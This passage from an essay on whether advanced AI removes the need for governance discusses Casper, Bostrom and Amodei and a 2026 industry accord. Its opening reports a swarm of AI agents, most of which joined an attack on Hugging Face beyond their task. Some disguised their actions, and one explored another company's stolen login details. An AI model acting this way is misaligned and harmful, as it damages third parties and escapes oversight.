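At other times the rules failed. One agent proposed something risky and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold. On 13 July an agent admitted it had accidentally posted under someone else's name. Agents then began signing important messages in a way others could verify, and at least 19 of them sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one recipient acted on a signature without checking it.

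None of these rules protected Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, although many recognised that it was outside their task. One called it malicious and refused. The attack shrank on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment for reasons METR could not establish. It ended the next day, when the company shut out the rest.

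The agents had enforced their rules about one another's files quite conscientiously, and some seem to have treated these as the only rules. One agent that had obtained another company's login details noted that the board had placed no hold on them, and concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to.

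## What follows for governing advanced AI now

Tighter controls at OpenAI might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Such controls could be a stopgap or the start of something permanent, depending on whether advanced AI would remove the need for rules. If it would, governance is needed at most during the transition, so people should build it with few resources and expect to dismantle it. If it wouldn't, the rules people make during the transition may shape the order that follows.

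People rarely claim in policy debates that advanced AI would remove the need for rules, but some assume the weaker claim that a superintelligence doing what people wanted could take care of everything else. In a comment on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader writes that getting a "superintelligent servant" right would basically mean the rest of the planning was "better left to someone else". The reader also lists other dangers, including terrorism and a tyranny that relies on robots. Leaving the planning to a machine would change who writes the rules, so even the weaker claim does not imply that there would be no rules.

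### Weighing the two mistakes

People have to decide how much governance to build before they know whether the claim is true.

| | People build rules now | People don't build rules now |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | They waste some effort, delay some benefits and may leave behind rules that nobody needs | They lose nothing in the long run, but have less protection during the transition |
| The claim is false | They have institutions when they need them, though these may be bad and hard to remove | Whoever is powerful at the time sets the terms |

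The table suggests a simple argument for making rules. Unnecessary rules waste time and money, whereas missing ones could leave billions of people at the mercy of whoever controls the machines. Homeowners buy fire insurance for a similar reason, without expecting a fire. Rules carry a risk that insurance doesn't, though, because bad ones can do a lot of damage.

A rough model shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *L* the loss if people need rules and have none, *W* the cost of building them, *b* the chance that they turn out badly, and *B* the harm they do in that case. Building is better when

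(1 − *p*)*L* > *W* + *bB*.

Suppose *L* is 100 and *W* is 5. If bad rules did no harm, people should build unless they were more than 95% sure of the no-rules claim. Now suppose the claim has a 50% chance of being true and bad rules do harm. If people could repeal bad rules within a few years, *B* might be 50, and building would still be better unless the rules had more than a 90% chance of turning out badly. If bad rules were permanent, *B* might be 1,000, and even a 5% chance would be too high.

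People could also wait. If there were a three in four chance that they could still write the rules in time later, the expected loss from not writing them now would be about 25 instead of 100, ignoring any losses from writing them later. Writing them now would then be worthwhile only if repealable rules had less than a 15% chance of turning out badly, or permanent ones less than a 0.75% chance. These numbers are invented, but the asymmetry clearly favours writing rules now if people can change them later, or if they will be impossible to make later. It gives little support to writing permanent rules now if they could wait.

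Even if advanced AI would eventually remove the need for rules, some rules would be worth having in the meantime. War could still break out in 2035 even if the world needed no rules by 2060, so a requirement to test dangerous systems before release might prove worthwhile long before it became unnecessary. But writing a tax code for a trillion AI workers would be wasted effort if those workers never needed one.

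### Whether today's concerns will be obsolete

In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argues that the work of making AI safe will never end. If humanity survives the arrival of transformative AI, he writes, the technology will either be controlled by one coalition or spread. He expects it to spread, as earlier technologies did. Nuclear weapons could have let one country dominate the world in the 1940s, but no country did.

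Once AI has spread, some of the people who control it will be malicious or reckless. Alignment, which means getting AI systems to serve their operators' goals, would not protect anyone from those operators. Casper points out that nuclear technology is already aligned in this sense, since reactors reliably make energy and bombs reliably destroy cities, yet people are still in danger from nuclear war because of their institutions. He therefore wants the AI safety community to concentrate on expertise in government, transparency and preparation for disasters. Nielsen (2024) takes a similarly long view in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, where he treats providing enough safety as a recurring challenge that also arises with genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

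Steven Byrnes, who works on alignment, replied that people need both kinds of work. He argued that even though some laboratories study dangerous viruses without adequate precautions, people should keep inventing better ones, because one group can make safe laboratories cheap and easy to use while another persuades researchers to use them. Casper agreed that such inventions were good, but thought people were more likely than not already good enough at alignment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, some of which disguised what they were doing, have since made this harder to believe.

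Another commenter rejected Casper's whole approach, arguing that systems far more competent than people would not face today's coordination problems because most of those problems are "things you can solve by being smarter". In this critic's view, humanity's choices will matter for a few decades at most. After that, humanity will have handed control to successors, which might be AI systems or much more intelligent people, and the critic expects them to have little use for present-day worries about institutions.

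Casper suspected that this view depended on a small regime taking over the world. The critic denied it and compared the coming change to the spread of democracy and the internet, which forced governments to work differently. On this view, it doesn't matter whether today's institutions survive, as long as whatever replaces them makes good decisions. The critic conceded that what might be called "institutional challenges" would remain.

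So the critic expects new institutions rather than none, and is probably right that superintelligence would fix many faults in the present ones, such as slow courts and regulators who can't understand the software they regulate. But the remark about coordination is too strong, because programs that can read each other perfectly may still have goals that favor different deals, and greater intelligence alone would not end the majority cycle over Ann, Ben and Cara's lake.

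The critic's timetable is a good reason to work on institutions soon. If people will hand over control within a few decades, the terms of that handover may be the last important rules they write. Casper shows that a need for checks on power could last, but not that people will always do the checking. One sympathetic commenter thought Casper's view fitted best if survival depended on a fairly long pause in the research most likely to produce runaway self-improvement.

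### Deciding what an obedient machine should do

Even if engineers solved alignment completely, someone would have to decide what to ask the AI for. In one thought experiment, today's leaders can have ten billion years of civilisation on Earth, with nearly every life better than the best anyone has lived so far, if people never use anything outside the solar system. Most leaders would probably accept at once. Wiser people might see this as a terrible mistake, because it gives up nearly all the good that people could do with the rest of the universe. Others might think it an excellent deal, and having an obedient AI would not settle who is right.

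The machine's controllers could spend years asking it to describe possible futures and argue for and against each one before settling this. But they would need to stop anyone from making an irreversible choice in the meantime, and to agree on who could end the period of reflection. If they couldn't reach agreement, they might end up with whatever happened by default.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn propose criteria for such decisions without choosing an ideology. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those priorities are now. For example, someone who cares only a little about economic equality today might reasonably want a firm guarantee of a minimum income in a much richer world, because it would cost so little. They calculate that 5% of world output could pay everyone $40,000 a year if the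 economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size.

In such a world, the difference between giving nothing and giving a little could matter more than the difference between a little and a lot. If a country became so rich that 0.1% of its income could give everyone on Earth an excellent life, giving that 0.1% would be vital, and raising it to 10% would matter much less. Bostrom and colleagues also argue that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of creating superintelligence, so she should share the benefits. Abundance would then create a need for rules, such as a treaty to guarantee her share.

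Other criteria concern the treatment of digital minds, which may be able to suffer without showing any sign that people recognise, and the way governments make decisions. Bostrom and colleagues want governments to be able to change constitutions quickly and set up global arrangements much faster than treaties usually allow. Speed would help people correct mistakes, but a constitution that a government can rewrite in a week would do very little to stop a would-be dictator.

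### Promises made before anyone has won

Nobody yet knows which company or country will build superintelligence first. Bostrom and colleagues compare this ignorance to the "veil of ignorance" in Rawls's philosophy, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of none. If ten countries thought they had equal chances of winning everything, each would therefore have a selfish reason to agree now that the winner must share, but the winner would lose that reason once it had won.

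This is a strong argument for making some agreements early, but whoever wins the race also has to keep them. Suppose two companies, X and Y, are both close to building AGI. They could agree to split the profits and take the same safety precautions, so that neither had to race. X might worry that Y would tell its AI to enrich Y's shareholders. The AI could create a second agent that secretly earned money and sent cheques directly to them. None of this money would pass through Y, so X would struggle to recover it by suing Y. The AI might also corrupt the court.

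Law-following AI is a proposal to build agents that obey the law even when their owners would profit from a crime. X and Y would promise to use only such agents and to let a neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, examine them. Both would instruct their agents to treat the agreement as binding. If X and Y went to court, neither could use an AI lawyer unless the other had equal access to it. X would then have much better reason to believe that Y's agents would comply with the agreement.

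The plan has gaps. Like Kolt's law-abiding agents, the plan's agents might behave well only while inspectors were watching. Agents also need to know whose law to follow when countries disagree, and their owners may move them to the country with the weakest laws. An agent that broke no law could still lobby for a change that freed Y from its promise. Even so, the parties need to trust each other before self-binding machines exist, and the proposal uses law to make that possible. The promise would be worthless unless the law remained in force after AGI arrived.

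### How early rules can go wrong

People who write rules early may badly misunderstand what they are regulating. Casper says that earlier research agendas for AI safety have little to do with today's main problems, and legislators are unlikely to have done better. Bostrom and colleagues warn that governments may rush through poor regulations, or write good ones that soon fall behind the technology.

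Voting rights for digital minds are an example. If a country gave a vote to every digital mind equivalent to a person because that seemed fair, a candidate with enough computers could create ten million supporters before the next election. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that a democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let people buy influence by paying for copies. One remedy they mention is to make a copy share its original's vote, so that copying never adds votes. A country that overlooked this problem could find the law very hard to repeal, because the ten million new voters would oppose the change. Ignorance here is a reason to delay giving copies the vote and to start working on the rule before anyone makes copies.

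Early rules may also protect companies that are already ahead. A firm with billions in revenue can afford permanent inspectors more easily than a start-up can, and large firms help to write the rules. In June 2026 OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal regulation. According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the company offered this full framework a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, while Washington was still searching for one. Casper adds that companies have a financial interest in presenting AI safety as a technical problem, since they could gain trillions of dollars by solving it. These interests are a good reason to have people without shares in the companies examine a proposal, though they don't make it wrong.

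A more basic worry is that a superintelligence might ignore human rules altogether. That would be a strong objection to a law addressed only to superintelligent systems, but a weaker one to laws for the companies that build them. Courts can still fine a company or close a data centre, and these laws could affect what kind of system the companies build. The laws would have to work before the system was beyond anyone's control.

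People might also repeal good rules because an AI persuaded them to. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that could get almost anyone to accept almost any deal. Consent would then be poor evidence that a deal was fair. They suggest consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. This might work if the adviser was honest and roughly as capable as the persuader, but someone would have to check both.

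Rules could also block some tools that might improve governance. AI mediators may help large groups find proposals that most members can accept, and cheap AI arbitrators could settle disputes that are too small for a court. An AI inspector could read two rivals' secret files and report only whether each was keeping an agreement, which would make it easier to enforce agreements such as limits on AI development. A law that kept AI out of courts and confidential files would prevent these uses.

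Such a law might still be sensible for now, at least for important cases, because current systems aren't secure enough to hold government secrets. The same tools could also help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup. People can begin with matters where mistakes do little harm, such as negotiating the temperature of an office. They could do this even if the development of more powerful models slowed, since existing models can already mediate simple disagreements.

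### The positions of 2026

The no-rules claim plays little part in the main policy disputes of 2026, which are about who should make rules for AI and how fast companies should develop it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects the kind of abundance that might seem to support the claim, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. Yet he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models. He says AI has begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

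In September Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where there were legal obstacles. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when studying models for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are capable enough to learn from, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

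Amodei's case depends on competition between companies and the slowness of governments. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. He therefore wants companies to set voluntary standards while legislators work on laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this did not commit him to any policy.

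In November, Amodei (2026) went further in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and regulate the pace of progress more generally. He called this period the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", which suggests that he expects the danger to pass, but he did not say that people could then do without rules. He still opposes a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the best of Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so the two disagree about how much restraint is enough.

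President Donald Trump refused to slow down for a different reason. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports his explanation that "whoever wins AI wins". This argument about rivalry between countries assumes that power will still matter after someone has won, whereas the no-rules claim implies that everyone could stop worrying about who had it. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* also objected to Amodei's proposal, but over who would write the rules, calling it an attempt to use "regulatory monopolies" to keep China down.

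On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models, including for unintended hacking, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure that any problems are fixed.

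The accord is a form of governance, since it sets general standards for a group of companies, but no state enforces it. It is closer to the Diamond Dealers Club than to a world without rules, although the club can ruin a dealer who defies it and the accord has no comparable penalty. It also leaves each company, like the Virginians with their hybrid cars, unsure whether the others are doing their share. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or a single method of testing, so one company's good report may mean less than another's. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which might help. They also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

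### What a lasting need for rules would not settle

Someone who rejects the claim that advanced AI would remove the need for rules could still oppose every one of these proposals. Drivers need a rule about which side of the road to use, but they can't work out from that need whether it should be left or right. Similarly, even if the power of AI companies must always be limited, it would not follow that embedded evaluators limit it better than heavy fines or public ownership. People would have to compare the likely results of each.

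It also doesn't follow that people need new institutions. Markets might still work well with superintelligence if governments kept enforcing competition law and used taxes to share the gains. Economists have proved that, under ideal conditions, a competitive market reaches a result in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. But that result could still leave one person owning nearly everything and eight billion others miserable. Sharing the gains would therefore depend mostly on taxes, and voters would have to decide how high to set them.

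A world state would need a much stronger argument. Bostrom and colleagues consider a singleton or intensive worldwide surveillance as possible responses if people would otherwise fail catastrophically to coordinate, for instance over a cheap weapon that could kill everyone. That condition may never arise, and narrower measures might be enough if it did. Many cross-border problems need only an agreement between governments. For example, Britain and France let each other's drivers in even though the two countries drive on different sides of the road.
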